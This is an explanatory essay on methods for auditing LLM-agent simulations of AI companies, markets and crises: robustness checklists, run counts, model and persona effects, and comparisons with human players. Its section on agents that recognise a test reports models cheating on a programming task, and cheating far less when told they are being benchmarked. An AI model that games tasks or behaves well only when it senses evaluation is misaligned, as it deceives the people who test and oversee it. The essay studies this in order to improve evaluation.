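Ye and colleagues sort the choices into a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations) to help researchers decide what to vary. It has five representation-level and eight design-level dimensions. The examples here apply it to a simulated AI market.

| Level | Dimension | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Representational format | Company profile as prose or as a table |
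| Representation | Instruction hierarchy | Rules before or after the profile |
| Representation | Linguistic framing | "Rivals" or "competitors" |
| Representation | Context representation | Last month's results as sentences or as JSON |
| Representation | Interaction sequencing | Whose announcement the prompt lists first |
| Design, agent | Model substrate | Which language model plays, and how random its replies are |
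| Design, agent | Agent specification | A cautious or an aggressive company |
| Design, agent | Internal state and cognition | Whether the agent writes a plan before it decides |
| Design, agent | Memory and temporality | Two months of memos or six |
| Design, interaction | Interaction protocol | Companies decide together or in turn |
| Design, interaction | Intervention design | The regulator acts publicly or privately |
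| Design, system | Environment structure | Who can see whose test scores |
| Design, system | Population and scale | Six companies or twenty |

A dimension's level doesn't determine whether changing it should affect the result. The choice of language model is a design decision, but a conclusion about companies shouldn't depend on it. Moral language is a matter of presentation, but people may respond to it too. Ye and colleagues call a change "context-relevant" if it corresponds to something meaningful in the process under study. A context-relevant change that alters the result shows where the claim holds, while any other change that alters it shows that the result depends on how the simulation was built.

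The Social Simulation Audit Card turns this into five steps. Suppose the claim is that when a regulator investigates one AI company, its rivals spend more on safety.

1. State the claim, its intended use and what has to stay true. Here, the rivals' average safety share might have to rise by at least two percentage points.
2. Place each planned change in TRAILS and say whether it is relevant to the claim. Whether the rivals hear about the investigation is relevant, but the layout of their profiles is not.
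3. Before looking at results, record the alternatives, the models, the number of runs, the tolerance and what will go untested.
4. Report how far each change moved the result, with its uncertainty, and whether the claim still held.
5. Limit the claim to what the tests support, and give it one of four verdicts.

The verdicts are:

- Robust: the claim held under every change tested, and the tests were broad and precise enough.
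- Scope-limited: it held only under some of the relevant conditions, for example when the investigation was public.
- Implementation-sensitive: an irrelevant choice, such as bullet points, substantially changed the conclusion.
- Inconclusive: the tests covered too little or were too imprecise.

Ye and colleagues rate the claim that gpt-5.2 agents cooperate stably as implementation-sensitive. They rated the claim that echo chambers exist as scope-limited in May, because the within-group share crossed 50% only in the more clustered networks, but changed this to inconclusive in October because nobody had specified in advance what would count as an echo chamber. The later rating seems fairer, since 50% has no special meaning with three groups of unequal size.

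The card's weakness is that the researcher decides which changes are relevant. If a result fails under some change, the researcher could declare that change relevant and present the failure as a limit on scope. Recording the decision beforehand makes this harder, and an outside reviewer could check the reasons.

### How much depends on the language model

In a larger experiment, reported in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated social network 595 times and regularly surveyed its agents on divisive questions. They randomized seven settings for each run: the number of agents (64 to 4,096), the language model, the shape of the network, whether like-minded agents started close together, whether agents saw their own survey answers, whether a biased news account was present, and the mix of personas.

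The choice of language model explained 9% of the variation in how much agreement changed, more than any other single setting. Agreement fell in 83% of the runs with one model and 36% of those with another. The biased news account had no measurable effect, possibly because one account was too weak.

Some settings also mattered only in combination with others. Letting agents see their survey answers almost stopped the loss of agreement in one model and made no difference in another. It also made agents who changed their minds more likely to join the majority, but only in networks of 1,024 agents or more. A researcher who tested this setting with 64 agents would have wrongly dismissed it. The four models began with different levels of agreement, which may explain part of the difference between them. All four were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

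Newer and larger models are sensitive to wording too. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 classic social-science experiments with eight recent models. They scored each model by how often it reproduced the direction of the human result, minus how often it reversed that direction. The scores ranged from 0.140 to 0.453. When they paraphrased the role instruction for the best model, GLM-5.3, in five ways, its score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593. Rewording one instruction thus changed the score more than switching among the eight models did. Choosing the best-scoring paraphrase would calibrate the simulation to the human results rather than validate it.

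In the same study, the choice of experiment explained far more of the variation than the choice of model. How important the model looks depends on what else the researchers vary, so this result is compatible with that of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues. They varied the settings of one kind of simulation, whereas Zheng and colleagues compared 30 different ones.

A model's behaviour may change even when its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how much GPT-4o's evaluations influenced an agent's preferences. The influence averaged 1.18 in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight repetitions in June, with the same protocol and the same dated version of the model. The researchers conclude that the provider silently updated the model, but exact zeros could also come from a fault in their own software. *Low-Cost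 Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which compares 44 models, also warns that providers change models and their settings without notice. A simple precaution is to run the same small set of prompts at the start and end of a project.

Moving to a newer model does not automatically improve a simulation. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared twelve models as simulated computer users. Their average scores differed by only 13 points, and OpenAI's smaller models did slightly better than its larger ones.

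### How many runs, and what counts as one

Suppose each run has a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the industry ends up spending more on safety. If the outcome occurs in a share p of n independent runs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 30 runs and a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. A margin of 10 points needs 97 runs, and a margin of 5 points needs about 385. Comparing two policies is harder because both rates are uncertain. With 30 runs for each, the margin on the difference is about 25 points, so the experiment would usually miss a real effect of 15 points. Rare disasters are also easy to miss. If none occurs in 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

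A simulation needs fewer runs when its outcomes vary less from run to run. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), 20 runs were enough to estimate the share of satisfied agents to within 5 percentage points, because the runs barely differed. The paper's software kept adding runs until the estimate was precise enough, which is a better rule than choosing 30 because other studies did. This can be slow, though. The analysis took about 2 seconds with the original model and almost two and a half hours when a single agent used a language model.

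These calculations count whole runs. A market simulation with 30 runs of 40 months also produces 1,200 monthly results, and a researcher who wants to use them has to correct for how much the months within a run resemble one another:

effective number = all observations ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of observations per run and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m at 40 and ρ at 0.3, the 1,200 results are worth about 94 independent ones. Near a rate of 50%, the margin is then 10 points, whereas a researcher who ignored the correction would report 3.

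Repeating the same question can also make results look more precise than they are. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, uses 225 short scenarios and asks each one 30 times. The model's answers hardly vary across repeats, so treating all 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. When agents interact, Zheng and colleagues treat the whole group or sequence of interactions as one observation.

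Running one model more times doesn't show how other models behave. A thousand runs of deepseek-v3.2 would have confirmed that the list made almost no difference in that model, but would not have revealed the 76-point gap in gpt-5.2. Researchers also can't treat three or four models as a random sample of all models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests that some methods for handling repeated answers from the same models need about 20 models to give stable results. Shared random seeds also link runs to one another. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) has 468 runs, but its 36 combinations of model, topic and seed reuse the same starting populations, so the paper presents its tests only as evidence of consistency within that set.

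### Reporting wordings, models and runs separately

A single average can hide differences between the results it combines. In an invented example, a team tests the claim about investigations with three models and four wordings, using 30 runs for each combination. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the rivals' safety spending rose.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
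| Model A | 80 | 77 | 83 | 80 |
| Model B | 90 | 30 | 87 | 33 |
| Model C | 47 | 50 | 53 | 50 |

Overall, 63% of the 360 runs support the claim, and the formula gives a margin of only 5 points, but this average doesn't describe any of the models. Most of Model A's runs support the claim, and its small differences between wordings could be chance. Model B's results depend on the wording. About half of Model C's runs support the claim under every wording, so the same starting point can lead to either result.

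The team should therefore report the spread of runs within each combination, the range across wordings for each model, and each model's result on its own line. More runs would make the estimate for each combination more precise but wouldn't reduce the differences between wordings for model B. If the team averages over models, it should say that the average describes only those three models.

Four wordings are also a small sample of the ways to write a prompt. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), researchers wrote two alternatives for every bullet point in their prompt and chose among the three versions at random. With ten bullet points, this gives 59,049 prompts, so a team can draw a new wording for each run much as it draws a new seed.

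The original ODD protocol has no place to record how a program assembles a prompt or turns a reply into an action, so *ODD+LLM* (2026) adds five sections for LLM agents. The additions are meant to make LLM simulations easier to repeat.

### Two objections

Some researchers object that every empirical method is sensitive to something. Surveys depend on the wording of questions, and older agent-based models depend on their parameters. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that this is why other fields have developed routine checks, such as repeating an analysis under every reasonable set of choices. The reply is convincing, though the objection is right that complete stability is the wrong standard. An agent that responds to moral language may be realistic, because people do too, but it is much harder to explain why a company would become less cooperative when its description is formatted as bullet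 points.

The other objection is cost, but an audit can change one dimension at a time. With two options for each of the 13 TRAILS dimensions, that takes 14 versions and, at 30 runs each, 420 runs. Testing every combination would take 8,192 versions and 245,760 runs, and it isn't necessary. In the market simulation of Dave and colleagues, with six companies and 40 months, 420 runs come to about 100,000 company decisions. Even at the higher of Larooij and Törnberg's two prices, that many calls would cost about $100. Longer prompts would cost more, but a funded project could probably still afford the audit.

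However, this smaller audit would miss combined effects like those Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues found in their simulated social network. Their design is a good compromise. They drew all seven settings at random for every run, so each run gave evidence about all seven, and 595 runs were enough to find several combined effects even though there were 1,024 possible combinations of settings.

For smaller budgets, Ye and colleagues recommend starting with the choices most closely tied to the claim, trying several alternatives for each, and using more than one family of models before making claims about LLM agents in general. They also want researchers to list what they did not test. The cost objection is reasonable for very large simulations, where even 30 runs may be too expensive. Researchers can still publish those results, but they should name the model and the prompt in the claim instead of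 writing about "AI companies".

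## Whether the agents decide as people and organisations do

A simulation can give the same result under every wording and model tested even if its agents don't behave like any real person or company. To check whether the agents are realistic, a researcher has to compare them with people. Averages are the easiest thing to compare, but human players and LLM agents can both take the risky option half of the time and still behave very differently.

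Suppose two groups play the two-company AI race, and half of all moves in each group are Unsafe. Players in one group toss a coin each round to choose their move, while players in the other copy their rival's last move. Half of the copying pairs started with both companies on Safe and the rest with both on Unsafe, and every pair has repeated its first move since. A government then makes every company play Safe for one round. In the next round the coin-tossers return to 50% Unsafe, but the copiers all play Safe from then on, because each has just seen its rival play Safe.

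A researcher who had each player's moves as well as the average could have told the groups apart before the ban. Each copier's rate is either 0% or 100%, while most coin-tossers' rates are near the middle, and only a copier's move can be predicted from the rival's last one. A simulation meant to inform policy therefore has to match how much behaviour varies between players, the sequence of their moves and how they respond to changed conditions.

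### People in the AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han's human experiment provides this kind of detail. Before analysing the data, they registered the predictions that a higher risk cap would change how often people played Unsafe and that people who liked risk would play Unsafe more. The data supported neither prediction. People played Unsafe about as often with the cap at 0.90 as at 0.60, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how often they played it.

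The rival's last move did predict whether a player chose Unsafe. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions, a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more later.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded the player's opening move. When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that a lead made another Unsafe move slightly more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all of these patterns after their registered predictions had failed, and describe them as exploratory.

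The players were also individuals playing alone, 44% of them South African and 11% Polish. An LLM agent that matched them perfectly would be a good model of such people playing this game, which is very different from being a good model of a board of directors.

### Models in the same race

Pham and colleagues compared 340 of these human trajectories (one player's moves and positions over a race) with 420 from seven language models, 60 from each. They used the first five rounds, which every race includes. To see what each group responded to, they trained a statistical model to predict a player's next move from five facts: the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap between the companies, the risk cap and the round number. The last column shows which fact contributed most to the predictions.

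| Player | Unsafe moves | Most useful cue, with its share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the companies (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Apparently the rival's last move (43%), but really the risk cap |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No strong cue |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Risk cap (35%) |
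| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Risk cap (40%) |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, played Unsafe at a rate between those of the other two Gemini models.

None of the models matches people in both how often they play Unsafe and what they respond to. GPT-5.4-nano has the closest average, with a rate of Unsafe play 2 percentage points from people's. But the rival's last move accounts for only 7% of the prediction of its choices, so the model would be a poor guide to whether one company's recklessness spreads to another. Claude Sonnet 5 resembles people in what it responds to, but it plays Unsafe less than half as often.

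Such an analysis can easily mislead, as it does for Claude Opus 5, which played Unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk cap and almost none at the highest. Opus 5 ran both companies in its races, so the rival's last move revealed the risk cap, and the statistical model could make the same prediction from either one. Opus 5's sharp response to risk therefore looks like reciprocity in the table. Opus 5 may well be playing more sensibly than the humans, who responded little to the change from 0.60 to 0.90. That difference is a fault in a stand-in for those people, even though it would be an advantage in an adviser.

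Pham and colleagues also used a clustering program to sort all 760 trajectories by similarity, without predefined categories. It found eleven common patterns and left about an eighth of the trajectories unassigned. All eleven patterns occurred among the humans, while the models were concentrated in a few. Three mostly Safe patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's trajectories, and two patterns in which both companies open with Safe covered all of Opus 5's and 93% of Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, but 52% of its trajectories fitted no pattern, so its behaviour was erratic rather than varied in the way that people's is.

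Some of this difference comes from the design. Each human pair consisted of two different people, while each model played a copy of itself from the same prompt, with no persona. Sixty plays by one person would presumably also look more alike than single plays by 340 people. The comparison is still relevant to simulations that use one model for every company, which is common because it is convenient. Pham and colleagues did not run their comprehension audit on these seven models, so some of the differences may come from models misreading the rules or scores.

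One apparent match between the models and people is weaker evidence than it seems. Human winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than human losers, and the gap in the models was about 20 points. An Unsafe move covers more ground, so players who use it more often tend to finish ahead, whatever their reasons. Most of this agreement therefore comes from the rules of the game and would appear even if players chose their moves at random.

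### Why the agents are so alike

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the term "average persona" for a model's tendency to give typical answers and leave out unusual ones. They trace it to training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text and so favours common ways of thinking over rare ones. In one of their examples, players each guess a number, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as human guesses do, but it chose the numbers in between much less often than people did.

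Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies that were highly cited or came from leading conferences, to see how often researchers check for this. Fourteen compared their results with outside evidence, usually from human experiments or observed behaviour. All fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and seven of those nine found less variety among the agents than among people. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend heavily on variety, such as how opinions polarise, and only four of those checked both the average and the spread. The sample is small, and Wu and colleagues chose it themselves and included a study of their own, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

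A lack of variety can reverse a conclusion as well as make it less clear. Wu and colleagues describe work by James Bisbee and others in which ChatGPT answered an American election survey as various citizens. Its answers were close to the real ones on average but varied much less. When the researchers used the artificial answers to estimate how people's characteristics relate to their opinions, some of the relationships had the opposite sign from those in the real answers.

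Not every simulation needs realistic variety. Wu and colleagues point out that Schelling's neighbourhoods become segregated even when all residents have the same preferences. They accept that agents with the right average behaviour but too little variation can still show the general shape of a collective result, as long as nobody uses them to infer exact proportions or the paths of individual agents. This seems right for questions about typical outcomes. But many questions in AI governance are about exceptions, such as the one company in ten that ignores a safety agreement. If all ten simulated companies decide alike, the simulation may never produce that company, and the agreement will look stronger than it is.

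More capable models may not help. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 reproduced the distribution of human choices in games of trust, fairness and cooperation, but it also cites work in which models become more deterministic as they become more capable. A designer can widen the spread of choices by making a model's replies more random, but this would also make the agents more like the coin-tossers, whose moves vary widely without depending on anything.

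### Personas that do too much or nothing

The usual remedy is to give each agent a different persona prompt. Wu and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee that the agents will behave differently. In an evacuation simulation they cite, agents with different personas differed as groups, but individuals took surprisingly similar routes.

Pham and colleagues found the opposite problem: willingness to take risks strongly affected how their agents played but made almost no difference among humans. They wrote six personas for a company's executive, from very cautious to very willing to take risks, based on the gambling task that the human players had completed. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised Unsafe play by anywhere from 50.5 percentage points (GPT-5-nano) to 98.3 points (GPT-5.6 Terra). Among the humans, average Unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% from the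 most cautious group to the boldest, and the correlation between risk-taking and Unsafe play was −0.015.

A designer who used these personas would get a varied set of companies, but the variety would come from a trait that hardly affected the volunteers. The personas could also hide what did affect them. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe in at most 3.3% of its moves with the two most cautious personas and at least 99.3% with the two boldest, whether it was leading or trailing. One line of the prompt fixed its behaviour so firmly that the state of the race could have little influence. Real companies might differ in their appetite for risk more than these volunteers did, but showing that would require evidence about companies.

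A persona prompt is better validated by how it changes an agent's decisions than by its wording. If a designer has data on how cautious and bold people differ in a situation, agents prompted to be cautious and bold should differ in the same decisions, in the same direction and by about as much. Without such data, the persona is an assumption, and the designer should vary it like any other.

### A crisis with 214 experts

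Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) built an early benchmark for wargames in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US President in a fictional 2026 crisis in which Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then caused accidental casualties among the Chinese crews, and in the second move the team had to plan a response to China's reaction. Over the two moves, teams could choose from 21 actions, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber attacks and military strikes.

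For the comparison, a single language model received the same briefing, wrote a discussion among six players and chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 such games for each configuration. For GPT-3.5, 16 of the 21 actions showed no statistically significant difference from the human teams in how often they were chosen. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This does not show that the rates matched, because 48 human teams are too few to reveal small differences.

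The count also treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 has the best score, but it was more likely than the two newer models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically. Oddly, it fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the President's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order.

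GPT-4 was closest to the human experts in consistency between moves, although it matched six fewer of their actions than GPT-3.5 did. Human teams that had chosen de-escalation in the first move acted aggressively in the second with a probability of 65%, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

The simulated discussions were the least realistic part. The players made short statements and seldom disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they should, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a discussion before choosing, their level of aggression came closer to that of the human teams, but they chose more actions in total, which made them less like the human teams in that respect. Personas had no significant effect in any of the three models. Even teams made up entirely of "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" chose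 much the same actions.

That seems to conflict with the very large effect of personas in the AI race. One likely reason is that the set-ups differ. In the race, the persona describes how the one executive who picks the move views the risk in question. In the crisis game, one model writes for six people at once and then decides for the team, so the personas may affect the conversation but not the decision. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it suggests that a persona check from one simulation is weak evidence about another.

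The three models are now old, but newer ones don't clearly do better. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would give agreement of about 17% to 33%, roughly the same as the models' second-round results.

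This disagreement is only limited evidence against the models, because there was evidently only one group of students per role (there were 22 roles with three decisions each, and 63 decisions in the first-round comparison). Another group might have disagreed with the first just as often. Without a measure of how far human groups agree with one another, we don't know how much agreement a good simulation should reach. The models' explanations were more telling. They emphasised stability, coordination and reducing risk, and contained little adversarial reasoning, which resembles the harmony that Lamparth and colleagues found two years earlier.

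Models from one developer may also behave similarly across versions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, found parallels with earlier research on nearly 32,000 decisions in strategic games. In that earlier research, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Claude adapted to its opponent. If Gemini plays all the companies in a simulated market, they may be ruthless because of the model rather than the market's rules. Assigning a different model to each company adds variety, but the differences between companies then come from how AI developers trained their models.

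### Companies and ministries

All of these comparisons use people, alone or in small teams, but a simulation of AI governance usually needs companies and ministries.

Suppose an AI company finds a dangerous flaw in a new model a week before launch. The head of safety wants to delay, while the heads of sales and research want to go ahead. The company launches if the three decide by majority vote, and delays if the head of safety has a veto. If the report about the flaw has to pass through two committees, it may reach the chief executive after the launch, and the model will have been released without anyone deciding to accept the flaw. A simulation whose LLM agents imitate all three managers perfectly can still predict the wrong outcome if it gets the company's procedures wrong.

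A single agent that plays a whole company leaves out the company's procedures. Its profile normally comes from public sources, as in the market simulation of Dave and colleagues, so it also lacks private information that may determine a real decision, such as an unpublished test result or a loan due in March. Using several agents that argue with one another is an improvement, but if they agree as readily as the simulated advisers did, the simulation still leaves out the company's internal factions. The designer can at least program the procedures directly, by specifying who sees the test result, who can stop a launch, and how long each step takes. The designer can also invent private information and vary it to see whether the conclusion depends on it.

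None of this shows that the simulated company resembles a real one. Pham and colleagues had 340 trajectories from human players in the AI race and could use them to estimate how widely people differ. No such sample of organisations exists, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models and each makes any particular strategic decision once. If a company delayed a launch, nobody can tell whether it would have done so nine times out of ten or only two.

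Researchers have to use substitutes. The easiest is expert review, in which people who have worked in such organisations look for mistakes. They are good at spotting what is missing, as when the campus planners noticed that the simulated stadium had no aisles. They are less reliable at judging whether a decision is realistic, since a fluent memo can persuade them too. It would be better to describe the situation to the experts before showing them the simulation, and have each write down separately what the organisation would probably do and who could block it. The researcher can then compare their answers with the simulation and with one another. If the experts disagree widely, their approval of a transcript is weak evidence that it is realistic.

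Documented decisions are stronger evidence because they really happened. A researcher can use minutes, inquiries or court records to reconstruct what a ministry knew on a certain date, give the agents only that information, and see what they decide. But the language model may have read about the outcome in training. Wu and colleagues warn that removing names doesn't solve this, because a model may still recognise the case from its details. The surviving records are also biased towards disasters, which lead to inquiries and lawsuits, so a simulation tuned to them may reflect how organisations fail and little of how they normally work. Records of many routine actions, such as how long an agency takes to answer each complaint, would be a fairer test of the simulated procedures than one famous crisis.

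Role-play by former officials and executives comes closest to providing a sample. Several teams can play the same ministry, as 48 teams played the President's advisers, and the researcher can measure how much they differ. This would also provide the baseline that the comparison with students lacked. A simulation that agrees with teams of former officials on 55% of decisions is almost as good as another team if two such teams agree with each other on 60%, but poor if they agree on 90%. However, a team that meets for an afternoon has no careers at stake, no rival department and no classified files. Its members may also play the ministry as they think it should have worked.

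Role-play by several teams seems the best of these for a simulation that will influence policy, since it is the only one that gives any idea of how much decisions vary. Documented decisions can then test whether the procedures are right. Even if the simulation does well on both, its results should be presented as what experienced people, following these procedures, would probably do. That is a much easier claim to defend than one about what a particular company will do.

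### Agents that recognise a test

Human players know that a wargame is a game, but a language model may detect signs in the same scenario that it is being tested for safe behaviour. AI developers use invented dilemmas for such tests, and a simulated AI company choosing between speed and safety looks much like one of them. If the model then makes the choice that a safety tester would want to see, the simulated company will act more responsibly than a real one would.

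Recent models recognise tests. Anthropic's 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". For the later Mythos 5.2, the company examined the model's internal activity as well as its text. In 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that the company does not report how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

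One small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" was added at the start. The previous version, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it shows that a simulation could be insensitive to such a cue with one version of a model and highly sensitive with the next.

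A researcher also cannot assume that the agents are too well behaved and adjust the results to compensate. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem, who altered models' internal representation of being tested. Safety-related behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models.

More realistic wording may not remove the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some suspicion may be unavoidable in high-stakes tasks, because models probably don't do such tasks in real use. A prompt that puts a model in charge of an AI company or a ministry has the same weakness.

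The AI race may show this effect because its moves are called Safe and Unsafe, and the two Claude models' low rates of Unsafe play could partly be a reaction to those words. However, Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low, which it would not have done if it were only choosing the move that sounded responsible. Repeating the races with neutral labels would help settle the question, provided the models first passed a comprehension check with those labels.

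In other simulations, a researcher can run the same scenario with different opening lines. One version might give no explanation, another might describe the exercise as a safety test, and a third might describe it as a study of how real companies behave, including when they behave badly. If the agents' decisions change, the result depends on what kind of exercise the prompt suggests. Asking the agents afterwards whether they thought it was a test can't replace this comparison, because their answers don't show what they recognised during the simulation. Searching their written reasoning will miss cases where they recognised a test but didn't write that down.

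How much this matters depends on what the agents represent. If they represent people, the researcher can tell them they are in a simulation, as human players also know, and judge them by how closely they match those players. A researcher who wants to know how an AI adviser would behave inside a ministry can't do this, because the simulation is meant to show how the adviser behaves in real use.

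## How goals, payoffs and starting values shape the outcome

Even if agents decided exactly as real companies do, they could choose only among the moves a designer gave them. In the two-company race, for instance, sensible agents will be reckless only because the designers set the risk cap at 0.10. The designers' choices are harder to spot in a larger simulation because they are spread across the list of actions, the scoring formula, the number of turns, the information in the prompts and the starting values.

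### Four AI companies in a race

In a proof-of-concept simulation from 2026, four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek) compete to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Each company is played by its own language model. The companies hold compute (processing capacity), capital and influence, and are scored from 0 to 100 on four "value axes": time horizon, transparency, risk tolerance and democratic tendency. The United States and China have the same kinds of resources and values, but theirs change through rules, events and a jury's decisions.

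Each turn is one year:

1. The program increases each country's compute and introduces any scheduled event, such as new tariffs.
2. Each company writes out its reasoning and proposes up to two actions without seeing its rivals' proposals.
3. A jury of three language models checks the proposals. A company can revise twice before it loses its turn.
4. The program carries out the actions and pays each company an income based on its influence and compute.
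5. A second jury scores the state of the world and how well each company behaved.
6. A third jury adjusts the two countries' values.

A company can buy compute, speed up its country's infrastructure, invest capital, build influence, publish a narrative that shifts someone's values, reduce a rival's influence or lobby its government. The available actions do not include international agreements, verifiable safety commitments or hardware sharing, though the designers want to add all three. They also do not include safety research or pausing. Companies can promise one another restraint in messages, but the simulation cannot produce a treaty, even if every agent would choose one.

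The scoring rule has an even more direct effect. A company's overall score combines a formula, which favours gathering resources, with the jury's score for conduct. If buying compute would bring a company 80 on the formula and 50 from the jury, while holding back would bring 60 and 80, buying is the better plan only if the formula counts for more than 60% of the total. In the designers' runs, more weight on the formula favoured buying compute and investing, while more weight on conduct rewarded honest messages and restraint. They report that the weights "heavily influenced outcomes", and they think it most realistic to adjust them to each scenario. That would make comparisons harder, since a tariff scenario and a calm one would also differ in what the players were trying to achieve.

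The designers ran the simulation dozens of times, but each run lasted only three one-year turns, and they make no claims about long-term equilibria. Such short runs favour whatever pays off quickly. They also keep each value axis within 15 points of its starting value, because it can move by at most five points a turn. A company that starts at 40 for transparency, for example, must finish between 25 and 55. The designers got the starting values by prompting language models, adjusted some by hand, and say that expert opinion would probably improve them. The resource figures came from earlier research.

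Several of the reported patterns have more than one explanation:

- Claude improved most on its starting position. This may be due to the model or to the position the designers gave Anthropic, and they could find out by having the models swap companies.
- DeepSeek kept becoming more transparent and democratic, seemingly against its own value sheet. The designers don't know why, and suspect that their architecture may encourage such behaviour. DeepSeek is also the only Chinese company, so it never has to share its country's compute, while the three American companies do.
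- Transparency increased after an "alignment breakthrough". But the designers define this event as a research result that shifts norms of cooperation, so they had written much of the finding into the event.
- The world scored higher in runs where companies used the message channel. The companies chose whether to use it, so the runs with messages may have been more cooperative to begin with.

The runs show that these language models respond to the scoring weights, and they suggest questions for a larger study. The runs give no reason to expect that real companies would cooperate, or that one of them would do better than the others. The designers call the analysis preliminary.

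### A market with a rule-based double

Dave and colleagues let the language models decide much less. In their simulated market, the models choose only budgets, regulatory actions and funding. They also ran the whole market with hand-written decision rules in place of the language models. Dave and colleagues call the simulation a "hypothesis generator".

Their case study examines what happens when the organisation behind a benchmark keeps its questions secret (a holdout). Companies can't prepare for questions they haven't seen, so one might expect secret benchmarks to be more accurate. In the simulation, every AI model has six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus some noise, and customer satisfaction is a weighted sum based on what customers need. The gap between score and satisfaction measures how far a benchmark misleads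 its readers.

When all 13 benchmarks went from public to secret, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The three widened in all ten LLM-driven runs. The cause is that a secret benchmark in this simulation weights the abilities differently from its public version, so the average score shifts by

sum over the six abilities of ability × (secret weight − public weight)

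The public clinical benchmark puts 65% of its weight on knowledge and 20% on reasoning. Suppose the secret version moves 15 percentage points from knowledge to reasoning, and a company's model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. Its overall score rises by 0.15 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.03, although neither the model nor its customers' satisfaction has improved.

Dave and colleagues checked this explanation in two ways. When they kept benchmarks secret but left the weights unchanged, the stable pattern disappeared, and each benchmark widened in 40% to 70% of runs. They also rescored the companies' abilities at the end of a run under both sets of weights, which reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. Rescoring the abilities from the start of a run gave the wrong direction on three. The simulation therefore adds information beyond the starting abilities, because companies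 first have to build up the abilities that benchmarks reward.

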